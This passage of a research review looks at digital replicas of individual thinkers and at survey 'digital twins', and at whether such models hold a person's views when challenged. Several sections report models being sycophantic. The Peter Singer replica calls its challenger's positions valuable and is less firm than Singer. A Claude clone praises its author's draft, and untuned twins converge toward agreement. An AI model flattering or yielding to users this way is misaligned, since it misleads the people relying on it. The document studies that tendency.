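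Evasive answers could still convince experts. On free will, 11 of the 25 experts chose one of DigiDan's answers and 8 chose Dennett's. Dennett had written that people have free will because they can ask for reasons and consider whether those reasons are persuasive, and that anyone who lost that ability would have to go into an institution. DigiDan's answer called the question huge and complex and noted that there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Philosophers with Dennett's view commonly make that point, which probably explains the answer's appeal. But at least as far as the researchers let it run, the answer never said whether people have free will, so a challenger would have had no position to attack and no starting point from which to measure drift.

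### A man who changed his mind

Only five experts picked Dennett's own answer to a question about whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a chess computer's beliefs are just convenient fictions. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous and can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Eleven experts chose an answer in which DigiDan wrote that some robots already have beliefs and desires, and cited the work of Rodney Brooks at MIT. Eight chose another of DigiDan's answers.

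Three years later, in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel argued that the experts knew Dennett's work too well. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was famous for the view that something has beliefs if one can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it and assuming that it acts rationally. On this view, a chess computer has beliefs. Dennett had become much more sceptical about AI by the end of his career, but his later writings made up a small part of the corpus. DigiDan's answer was therefore arguably truer to Dennett's work as a whole than Dennett's own.

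It is less clear how much Dennett's view had really changed. In a July 2022 letter quoted by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, he said he wished he had added another sentence to his answer. He still insisted that chess computers are very limited agents of a sort, and that one can predict their moves by attributing beliefs about the pieces to them. So part of the apparent change may have come from writing a short and witty answer. Dennett used the letter to qualify his answer, which the experiment did not let DigiDan do.

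Schwitzgebel concludes that a digital replica is a snapshot, or an average, of what a person produced over time. An average can misrepresent how firmly the person held a view, as well as the view itself. An author might defend one view for thirty years, meet a good argument against it, and defend the opposite view for the next ten, writing the same amount every year. A model that reproduced these proportions would give the old view three quarters of the time. Two independent answers would contradict each other in 37.5% of cases (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), and the model would seem to waver even though the author never did. Giving more weight to recent work might help, but when a reader suggested this, Schwitzgebel warned that too much weight on too small a corpus can produce strange or unstable results.

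Schwitzgebel's post grew out of work by his student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz. Sharma thinks that every replica must trade off fidelity to the person's texts against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote, while too much novelty would make its answers random or generic. Sharma compares this to recommending a restaurant, where a good suggestion is neither the usual place nor a random one.

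A replica could be very faithful to an author's texts and still have little to draw on when an unfamiliar objection tests its firmness, because any reply would need some novelty. Schwitzgebel gives no results for how e-Schwitz responds when someone disagrees with it. He reports a suggestion from the philosopher Aaron Zimmerman, who thought that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further and that a model would have to question itself to do the same.

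Every test of DigiDan consisted of one question and one answer. Schwitzgebel and colleagues emphasise that their experiment was not a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, because that requires substantial back-and-forth. They assume that Dennett experts would have reliably identified the model in an extended conversation. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time and had no memory beyond them. Strasser and colleagues found it fairly easy to expose their models by asking about their earlier responses, and people who challenge a model often ask such questions.

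Nobody can now run the missing test on DigiDan, because its builders deleted the model after Dennett's death. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) reports that they had agreed with Dennett to give no third party access to it and not to let it outlive him. Someone could train a newer model on the same books, but would have to rely on old recordings and correspondence to see how Dennett himself responded to pressure.

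### Models of novelists

Fine-tuning has been far more successful with literary style. The main evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, which compared models with 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of each author's style. The researchers also tested the 30 GPT-4o models that were each fine-tuned on one living author's complete works.

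Judges saw a human imitation and a machine imitation without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw an original passage by the author and chose the imitation that captured its voice better. To judge quality, they chose the better piece of writing. The judges were the 28 writers, who never assessed their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers.

| Readers and what they judged | Prompted models: odds ratio (share choosing the model) | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio (share choosing the model) |
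|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds that a reader chose the model's passage by the odds that the reader chose the human's. If readers chose the model 74% of the time, the ratio is (0.74/0.26) ÷ (0.26/0.74), or about 8.1, although they chose the model less than three times as often as the human. Still, the expert readers, who had clearly preferred human imitations to the prompted models' attempts, clearly preferred the fine-tuned models' style to that of the human imitators. The fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors.

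The models' passages were compared with imitations, not with writing by Rushdie or Atwood themselves. More importantly, the comparison didn't test firmness, because each passage was written to fit a description of what should happen in it, and nobody then disputed anything the model had written. A novelist's style is also weak evidence of the novelist's own positions, since a narrator may hold views that the author finds absurd.

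Fine-tuning removed many marks of the assistant. One AI detector classified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés were a much weaker sign that the text was machine-written. The experiment doesn't show whether the assistant's agreeableness disappeared too, because no one measured how the models responded to disagreement before or after training.

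The size of an author's corpus made almost no difference to readers' preferences. Past a certain point, more pages may add little to what a model learns about an author's sentences. Resistance to pressure could be different, because it may depend more on how many challenges the author faces in the corpus.

A model can also imitate an author successfully by copying. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compares prompted models' imitations with existing text, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. Different texts by the same human author scored 0.33 on average. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 0.90 and 0.92, and instructions not to copy barely lowered its score. The same instructions lowered GPT 5.2 Pro's score from 0.29 to 0.10. A copied paragraph has the author's style and opinions, but it doesn't show what the model would write after an objection.

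Copying from the training texts doesn't seem to be a problem in either study of fine-tuned models. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that DigiDan shared only 21 strings of six or more words with its training texts, and most of them were stock philosophical phrases. The novelists' models did not reproduce passages from the books word for word.

*Beyond Profile* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a model has learned an author's reasons. It scores CharacterBot, a model of the Chinese writer Lu Xun, on both content and style. One question was why the most effective critic of classical texts is someone who has read them. CharacterBot answered that such readers can spot the flaws, which is close to what Lu Xun wrote in an essay. An untuned Llama model attributed the criticism to a loss of passion for the classics. Knowing an author's reasons ought to help a model defend the author's positions,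 but this question doesn't test that because it already contains Lu Xun's conclusion. A model that merely agreed with the user would also agree with Lu Xun. To distinguish the two, the test would need a user who denies the conclusion.

### Reports from people who built models of themselves

Several people have trained models on their own writing and described the results. They know the author better than any outside judge could, but their reports are mostly one person's impressions, often of outputs that person selected. This makes the reports weaker evidence than the reader experiments.

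The blogger nostalgebraist ran a Tumblr bot that users called Frank. The first versions used GPT-2 models fine-tuned on nostalgebraist's blog. They sounded like the blog on the surface but made little sense. Later versions used better base models and were also trained on a growing collection of other people's Tumblr posts, which made the voice more generic. A final training pass over nostalgebraist's blog alone brought back some of the blogger's voice, but Frank's claims about its own traits still varied wildly from post to post. That is a poor sign for any disposition that needs to persist across conversations, though it doesn't show that the bot gave in to pressure.

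Frank's software generated about ten candidate posts and chose among them with several classifiers, the most important of which predicted how many likes and reblogs a post would get. According to nostalgebraist, this made the bot less sycophantic, if anything.

Selection on this scale could hide almost any of the underlying model's tendencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model concedes in 60% of its drafts, and that the filter picks a defiant draft whenever there is one because defiant replies attract more attention. The bot will then concede in public only when all ten drafts concede, which happens about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). Readers would see an exceptionally stubborn character, but the stubbornness would come from the filter, and the model and the person it was meant to imitate might not share it.

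The #IAN model had more promising training text because it included chat messages, which, unlike most books, often contain live disagreements. In *Making of #IAN*, Jan Hendrik Kirchner describes fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model, on about 50 megabytes of his own emails, chat messages and private notes. The model could barely hold a conversation and usually failed to answer direct questions. When asked about the capital of Spain, it produced a string of further questions, including one about the length of the human foot. When Kirchner instead gave it the start of a sentence about Spain's capital, it answered Seville on the first attempt and Madrid on the second.

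Kirchner found #IAN most useful for lists of ideas, and recommended sampling several times and keeping the best result. The model's response to a challenge would have been hard to interpret, since it might have changed the subject before anyone objected. He kept the weights private because the messages involved other people, so outsiders could not test the model. This problem is likely to be common, because people have the most reason to withhold the writing that records their concessions most honestly.

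Kirchner (2025) gave up fine-tuning when he returned to the project in *making of ian v2*. The new version is an Anthropic Claude model that searches his notes and is prompted to act as his clone. He considers it better in every way that matters to him, and it can cite details he has forgotten. When asked to check a draft of his post, it approved of the direction, praised the honest tone and called one line perfect. Kirchner might have been as pleased with the draft himself, but an assistant might well have praised any author's draft.

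In *AUTOGEN*, Mann, Earp and colleagues fine-tuned three GPT-3 models, each on the academic papers of a different member of the team, and a fourth on all three members' papers combined. Many of the outputs were better than the untuned model's in style, overall quality and new ideas, but quality also varied more. Anyone testing whether such a model resists pressure would need to challenge it many times, because a single failure might reflect a bad sample more than the model's usual response.

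Mann and colleagues were interested in academic drafting and evaluated the models for that, but their design also allowed an unusual comparison. They could have put the same objections to the three living authors and their three models, and used the fourth model, fine-tuned on the pooled papers, to check whether training on one person's papers added anything.

### A replica under questioning

The most direct test of firmness would be to challenge a fine-tuned author model over several turns and compare its replies with its author's. No such study turned up in one search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2025 and 2026 and a few web searches for author models and philosopher chatbots, but a search this short could easily have missed one.

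The closest case found is an interview with a replica of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) prints the whole conversation and Singer's reaction. Sankalpa Ghose built the replica, Peter Singer AI, by giving a language model detailed instructions and letting it retrieve passages from a library of Singer's writings and interviews. This makes it a prompted twin, not an author model in the sense used here, so it can't show what fine-tuning does. But an informed person did disagree with it for several turns, and the real Singer later said where he would have answered differently.

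Matti Häyry, a philosopher who knows Singer personally, questioned the replica in December 2024. He first asked whether caution required scientists to stop experimenting on *C. elegans*, a roundworm that meets some criteria for sentience, or to accept strict ethical scrutiny. The replica recommended scrutiny but not a general halt. Häyry replied that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to continue, and the replica told him that he understood the precautionary principle correctly. He later argued that scientists expose the worms to odours the worms avoid, and said he wasn't allowed to do the same to people. The replica called his concern important and his reflection valuable. It also called his view that humanity should peacefully die out a thoughtful contribution to ethical debate.

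Singer thought the replica had got nothing really wrong, but agreed with Häyry that it was evasive. He described it as "less ready to state a firm opinion than I am" and less likely to argue back. He would have said more clearly that an animal with a few hundred neurons probably can't feel pain. He would also have contested the claim about odours, since farting in public is not a crime. And he would have objected that Häyry's negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to preventing suffering, forbids pricking one person with a needle to make billions much happier.

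This is the most direct comparison in any of these projects between the firmness of a replica and that of the person it imitates, and the replica was less firm. The comparison is rough, though, because there was only one interview, Singer had read the transcript before he said what he would have done, and nobody recorded his positions or the replica's on a scale.

It is even uncertain how much the replica changed its position. Häyry (2025), in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, recalls that it first argued that the benefits of research outweigh a negligible harm, then gradually moved towards precaution as he "pressed gently". But in the printed transcript, his first question mentions precaution and the replica's first answer already favours it. The replica conceded the point about the burden of proof, but kept weighing benefits against harms for most of the conversation,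 and Singer noticed that it ended with a utilitarian answer. It may therefore have yielded more in manner than in position, and may have differed from Singer most in the arguments it never made.

Some of that mildness was deliberate. Ghose had instructed the replica to "aim to provide excellent, friendly and efficient replies at all times". *Is that what I think like?* (Ghose, 2025) calls this an artistic choice and compares the replica to a portrait. According to Ghose, Singer found an earlier version's answers accurate about his views but less direct than his own prose, and noticed the word "delves", which he says he never uses. Ghose responded by adding a description of Singer's style and rules about words to avoid. He thinks it would be harder to make the replica argue back, because some users try to manoeuvre it into controversial statements that Singer would not make.

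It remains unclear how much of the softness came from the instruction to be friendly. The underlying language model might have been just as accommodating anyway, and a second interview without that instruction would have helped separate the two causes.

Häyry also suggested that the replica might be right about where Singer's published work leads, even if Singer disagreed. In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer (2025) answered that he can always say that some of his past writings were mistaken and explain why. A test of firmness should therefore compare a replica with how the author now responds to objections, since old books may support a position that the author would readily give up for good reasons.

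Singer also said that he expresses himself more strongly to a colleague than to a high-school student, almost without noticing. This would affect how firm he seemed in a transcript. Because the replica often has no information about who it is talking to, Singer thinks a less confrontational approach is a reasonable default. He suggests that it could ask users about their background and adjust its replies. A fair comparison would need to give Singer and the replica the same information about the person objecting, because replies that seemed too soft for Häyry might be about right for a sixteen-year-old.

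## Survey twins and the prediction of unseen answers

Singer's comparison with his replica was based on a single conversation. Survey researchers can compare thousands of people with their digital twins, because both answer the same questions on the same numbered scales. But almost all of this work measures how well twins predict answers that nobody has disputed.

### How researchers build and score a survey twin

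*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves. Over the first three waves, each participant answered 500 questions: 279 about personality, 85 testing reasoning and knowledge, 34 about economic preferences such as patience, 14 about demographics, 48 from classic experiments on biases in judgment, and 40 about whether they would buy a grocery product at a given price. The researchers held out the last two groups, 88 questions in 17 tasks, and put each person's other answers into a prompt as plain text. They then asked a model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, to answer the held-out questions as that person would.

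For questions with numerical answers, they scored each prediction like this:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. On a yes-or-no question, it scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The twins averaged 71.72% over the 17 tasks.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) bases its agents on interviews instead. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads a participant's transcript and predicts their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely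 with the interview. The agents predicted the participant's exact answer 69.4% of the time.

Both are prompted twins, with no fine-tuning on the person's answers or interview.

### What normalised accuracy measures

People don't answer the same question in the same way every time, so even a perfect twin could not score 100%. Toubia and colleagues therefore repeated the 88 held-out questions in the fourth wave, at least two weeks after the participants had first answered them. Using people's first answers to predict their second gave an accuracy of 81.72%. Normalised accuracy divides the twin's score by this figure:

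0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 0.88

Dividing raw accuracy by normalised accuracy also shows how often people reproduced their own answers. If a report gives a raw accuracy of 0.72 and a normalised accuracy of 0.88, people did so about 82% of the time (0.72 / 0.88 ≈ 0.82). For Twin-2K-500, calling this the share of reproduced answers is slightly imprecise, because someone who moves from 5 to 6 still gets most of the credit.

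| Method | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Twin-2K-500 held-out tasks** | | |
| Random guessing | 59.2% | 0.72 |
| Prompted twin | 71.7% | 0.88 |
| The same people, retested | 81.7% | 1.00 |
| **General Social Survey** | | |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Agent given demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Agent given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
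| The same people, retested | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Random guessing gets a normalised accuracy of 0.72, so the Twin-2K-500 twins' score of 0.88 covers a little over half of the distance between random guessing and the participants' own consistency. An earlier version of the interview study became known for a figure of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses was also normalised. It adds that the study's agents had shown fidelity on questionnaires and tasks, not in live interaction with people who know the person.

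The denominator, retest consistency, measures how stable people's answers are when nobody is pushing, not how firmly they hold their views under pressure. Someone may rate a carbon tax 6 out of 7 in January and again in February, then drop the view the first time a friend objects. Someone else may have a lower retest score because the scale is vague and they waver between 5 and 6, yet never give up their position in an argument.

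A twin's consistency is even less informative. Toubia and colleagues ran nearly all of their twins at temperature 0, where a model gives almost the same answer each time, whoever it is imitating. They also instructed the model to remain consistent with the person's previous answers. If somebody argued with such a twin and it did not change its answer, that instruction might be the reason.

### Individual people or population averages

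Accuracy can be high even if a twin has learned very little about its person, as the Twin-2K-500 group showed in a much larger test. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of the original participants, with 164 outcomes on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. For each outcome, it also reports the correlation across people between the humans' answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

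| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers about their character, abilities and preferences raised accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no information about them, and by a statistically insignificant 0.002 over giving it only their demographics. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 it is still low, corresponding to about 4% of the variation between people.

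Peng and colleagues give an example in which correlation improves while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics answer 3 and 3, while twins based on all their data answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second pair's answers show which person feels less in control. The same distinction between accuracy and correlation applied to drift in the four-person example.

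The twins also differed from one another less than the humans did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

Some of the weakness may lie in the survey data. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal information plus up to 650 other people's actual answers to the new question, and its correlation still remained below 0.29. Five hundred answers apparently contain limited information about how someone will react to something new, which makes it less likely that a questionnaire about other things could predict a person's firmness.

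In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined whether twins could replace some of the people in a study. Using 12 behavioural studies rebuilt from Twin-2K-500, they found that twins can reproduce average human effects while providing little information about which individuals differ from the average. They point out that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among participants would change neither the average nor the spread. Researchers can correct a wrong average by surveying some real people, but this correction can't supply the missing information about individuals. Similarly, someone building twins could correct them if they all yielded one point too much, but not if their yielding were unrelated to that of the people they represent.

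Most survey twins are built from a person's questionnaire answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used people's own writing. Their study is the closest of these to an author model, although they too put the text in the prompt. They gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 users, averaging about 870 words per user, and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user.

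The average errors looked reasonably low, but often not because of the posts. When predicting openness to experience on a scale from 1 to 5, the open model Gemma was off by 0.49 with the posts and by 0.47 without them. Even without the posts, it did much better than sampling from the general population's scores, which gave an error of 0.68. The posts did help in some cases. For instance, they reduced GPT-4's error on agreeableness from 0.69 to 0.60.

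Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of people. GPT-4's error on openness was 0.50 overall, but about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter. These are old models and short texts, so a current model with a whole book to read might do better. But the models were least reliable for people far from the average, as an unusually stubborn philosopher would be.

Newer models still have this problem. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a long-running panel of Dutch households to predict people's later answers from their earlier ones. On the panel's core questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when it knew nothing about the respondent. The best twins, which used Gemini 3 Flash and looked up relevant earlier answers, matched 53.6%. They did best on questions that most people answer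 alike and on respondents with common answer patterns. When the researchers sorted people into groups with similar answers, the twins mostly failed to reproduce the groups.

Even for a simple yes-or-no decision, a twin's accuracy can fall far below the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, looked only at the grocery purchases in Twin-2K-500. In their test sample, people repeated 85.0% of their own decisions, while a twin given the full survey history correctly predicted about 57% of them. Replacing that history with evidence on two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, raised the twin's accuracy to about 62%.

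Other studies got considerably better results. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a German socio-economic panel and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The twins' best accuracy was 78.8%. Their best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the average in Peng and colleagues' studies. Park and colleagues' agents with both interview and survey data matched their own person on 73% of answers and a generic simulation on 64%, so they did more than reproduce the model's default answers.

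Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how closely the predicted answers relate to the information a twin is given. The German panel covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer often helps predict another. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews state the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and give a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues instead tested reactions to new material.

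Park and colleagues found a similar contrast. Their participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Adding interviews and survey answers to the demographics did not make the agents' choices more accurate. The correlation with people's actual choices was 0.56 for agents with demographics alone and between 0.45 and 0.50 for agents with more information. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act under particular incentives. Holding a position against an opponent is also a way of acting in a particular situation, so the games may be a better guide to firmness than the attitude questions.

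### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning is rarer in this field, and researchers who have tried it pooled many people's data and described the individual in the prompt. None of these studies trains a separate model on each person.

Toubia and colleagues lightly fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on data from 500 participants. It reached 69.61% accuracy, about two points below the same model with only a prompt. They call the attempt preliminary. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500, but it did not beat their best prompted twins, whose answers had a correlation of 0.232 with people's answers. They also tried Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because Llama was a weaker starting point.

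Park and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, then tested it on participants who were not in the training data. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than the 72.8% of the much larger Claude Opus 5.5. When they trained it with demographics instead of interviews and surveys, it reached only 62.2%, so the training helped the model use detailed personal information.

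But the model had been trained on other people's answers to the same questions used in the test. It could learn, for instance, which interview remarks go with distrust of the press, and apply that pattern to a new participant. None of the new participant's own words were used in training. The result is good evidence that pooled fine-tuning can help a model predict an individual's answers to questions it was trained on, but it provides almost no evidence about training on one person's writing.

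On the economic games, the fine-tuned model's average error was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for the prompted agents. It did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A model fine-tuned to predict drift could appear accurate in the same way.

### Whether the held-out tasks apply pressure

None of the 17 held-out tasks in Twin-2K-500 challenges an answer that the participant has given, though a few come closer than others.

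| Held-out tasks | What participants do | Nearest thing to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, anchoring and seven other judgment tasks | Answer one of several versions of a question | Wording, or a number in the question |
| Sunk cost | Choose between two coffee shops | Money already spent at one of them |
| Myside bias | Judge whether a country should ban a dangerous foreign car | Loyalty to one's own country |
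| False consensus | Rate ten policies and estimate public support for them | Their own guess at what others think |
| Four other tasks on risk and chance | Rate products, decide on a vaccine, place bets | None |
| Pricing | Accept or decline 40 products | The price |

Framing and anchoring tasks are the easiest to mistake for tests of firmness, because in both, people's answers change for no good reason. In the framing task, participants choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Half read that the first programme will save 200 people, and the other half read that 400 people will die under it, which is the same outcome. The second programme is a gamble. On a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers favour the gamble, the first group averaged 2.85 and the second 3.84.

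That difference of about one point is between two groups of people. Each participant saw only one wording, and saw the same one again in the fourth wave, so the dataset doesn't show how much any one person's answer would change with the wording, as a measure of drift would. The twins reproduced the framing effect on average, but nobody can check whether the people most affected by the wording had the twins most affected by it.

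Anchoring also differs from pressure in that it affects people while they are still forming an answer. In one of the anchoring questions, participants first judge whether the tallest redwood is taller or shorter than a given height, and then estimate its height. Those who saw 1,000 feet guessed 839 feet on average, and those who saw 85 feet guessed 165. They had no position to defend yet, nobody disagreed with them, and they may not have noticed the influence. A person could be very easy to anchor on the height of trees and still refuse to change their mind about abortion.

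A second anchoring question, about the number of African countries in the United Nations, shows that a twin's answer can stay the same because the model can produce the correct answer, rather than because the twin resists the anchor. The human participants did not know the answer, and their estimates depended heavily on the number they saw first. Whichever number the twins saw first, 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54.

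The sunk cost task seems a little closer to a test of stubbornness. Some participants imagine that they have just paid $50 for a discount card that lets them buy coffee for $1.50 a cup at a distant shop, and that a nearby shop then opens, selling coffee for $2. These participants planned to buy 10.6 of their next 20 coffees at the nearby shop, compared with 14.9 for participants who faced the same prices without having bought a card. The twins showed the opposite effect. But no one in the task tries to talk participants out of sticking with their purchase.

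The twins' prompts contain some hints about firmness. Participants had to mark statements such as "I'm always willing to admit when I make a mistake" as true or false. But that statement comes from a scale designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably, so agreeing with it may reflect vanity more than open-mindedness.

In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) turned hints of this kind into a profile of how each person makes decisions, including how they deal with uncertainty and how much they want questions settled. They told the model that wrote the profiles that it cannot reliably predict some biases for an individual, including framing and anchoring. In a test with 100 respondents, adding this profile to a description of the person's background did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Adding a profile of the person's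 values and preferences improved it by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points, mostly on the pricing questions. The decision profile might matter more in a test that challenged people's answers, which these tasks do not.

The false consensus task comes closest to what such a test needs. Participants rated their support for ten policies, including contested ones such as a carbon tax and increased deportations, and rated them again in the fourth wave. If someone had argued against the views of a random half of the participants shortly before the second rating, the researchers could have measured how far those people drifted, using the other half as the control. The twins, however, did not always start from their participants' positions. About 45% of the participants supported increased deportations, while 74.1% of the twins opposed them.

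## Twins compared with real people whose opinions were challenged

The Twin-2K-500 participants rated ten policies twice, but nobody argued with them in between. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected ratings before and after real discussions. In the current version of their benchmark, 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four discussed 107 contested statements, such as "Abortion can be justified" and "Angels are real". Language models then simulated the same discussions with a digital twin in place of each participant. Researchers can therefore compare how much each person's ratings changed with how much their twin's ratings changed.

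### How the discussions and simulations worked

Each session lasted 25 to 30 minutes and dealt with one statement. The four members first rated it privately from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and explained their rating. In each of the three rounds that followed, everybody wrote a short public post, read a partner's post and chatted with that partner for four minutes. Each member met the other three once. At the end, the members privately rated the statement again. GPT-5-mini rated the opinion in each public post on the same scale, and its labels agreed with human raters' labels about 90% of the time.

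Nobody was told to change anyone's mind. A participant whose opinion stayed the same may have resisted three people who disagreed or met three who agreed. One whose opinion changed may have heard a good reason to change it. So the data measure all changes of opinion, only some of which came from yielding to pressure.

Each twin's prompt listed the person's age, education, income, politics, religion, occupation and other background facts. It also included the person's opening rating, their explanation for it, their first public post, and permission for the model to "change or maintain" its belief. The researchers then ran the twins in two ways. In the full simulation, the four twins talked only to one another after that first post. In next-message prediction, the researchers gave a twin everything that its person and the partners had actually written so far, and the twin generated the next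 message.

Neither setting gives the twin exactly the challenge its person faced. In the full simulation, the twins write their own arguments, so a twin may meet much weaker opposition than its person did. In next-message prediction, the opposing arguments are the real ones, but the prompt also contains the person's own replies. If the person admitted to the second partner that they had been wrong, that admission is in the twin's prompt.

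### Three measures of error

Chuang and colleagues score the twins with three averages:

single-opinion error = average of |twin's stance − person's stance|

opinion-update error = average of |(twin's last stance − twin's first stance) − (person's last stance − person's first stance)|

opinion-convergence error = average of |change in spread among the twins − change in spread among the people|

The first two measures compare each twin with the person it represents. If a person moves from 6 to 5 and the twin moves from 6 to 2, their changes are −1 and −4, so the update error is 3. The third measure compares whole groups. Spread is the standard deviation of the four members' stances, so a negative change means their stances ended up closer together.

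The benchmark's update error comes closest to comparing a twin's drift with its person's, but it adds less information to the single-opinion error than its formula suggests. When a twin starts from its person's own rating, the starting points cancel, and the update error is just the distance between their final opinions. Across the models that Chuang and colleagues tested, the two errors were almost perfectly correlated.

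An average error also can't show whether people who drift more have twins that drift more. In the earlier four-person example, the people drift by 0, 0, 2 and 2 points. The update error is 1 if the twins all drift by 1 point, if they never move, or if they drift by 1, 1, 3 and 3 points, although only the last set reproduces the differences between the people.

### Over-convergence, before and after fine-tuning

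The main fine-tuning experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained as an assistant. The researchers showed it a participant's prompt and the conversation so far, and trained it on the participant's actual next message. One version of the training set contained 17,057 such messages. They used the usual objective of predicting the next words, with no separate reward for matching a change of opinion. A run took eight or nine hours on a single graphics processor.

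The researchers tested the model in two ways. In the first test, it played people from 135 new groups discussing topics from the training data. In the second, it played new people discussing 32 topics that were absent from the training data. The researchers used messages from the test groups to choose which stage of training to keep, which could make the results look slightly better.

Untuned twins showed over-convergence, meaning they came to agree with one another more than the real people did. The table gives the average change in spread in the full simulation.

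| | People | Untuned twins | Fine-tuned twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private opinions, new people | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| Public opinions, new people | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Private opinions, new topics | −0.08 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Public opinions, new topics | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.08 |

If a group's ratings are 1, 3, 4 and 6, and one member moves from 1 to 2, the spread falls by about a third of a point. The spread fell by roughly that much in an average group of untuned twins, and by less than a third as much in the real groups. After fine-tuning, the twins' private opinions converged only about as much as real people's did, or slightly less.

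The pattern is clearest for private opinions. On new topics, the untuned twins' public posts converged about as much as people's did, so there was nothing for fine-tuning to correct. The other fine-tuned models also improved on private opinions. With new people, the change in spread went from −0.58 to −0.08 for Qwen3.5-4B and from −0.48 to −0.22 for Mistral-7B.

Over-convergence doesn't seem to be an artifact of the method. The untuned Llama twins over-converged at every temperature the researchers tried. When human raters replaced GPT-5-mini for 20 of the groups, private disagreement still fell more among the untuned twins (by 0.33) than among the people (by 0.11). In a subset of 39 groups, people's private opinions shifted by 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the statement, while the untuned twins' shifted by 0.14 towards agreeing, so the twins weren't simply exaggerating what people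 did.

Fine-tuning also reduced the errors that compare twins with people, again in the full simulation.

| Average error | New people, untuned | New people, fine-tuned | New topics, untuned | New topics, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, single opinion | 1.81 | 0.98 | 1.82 | 1.04 |
| Private, opinion update | 1.73 | 0.90 | 1.79 | 0.99 |
| Private, convergence | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
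| Public, single opinion | 1.59 | 1.14 | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| Public, opinion update | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.70 | 1.10 |
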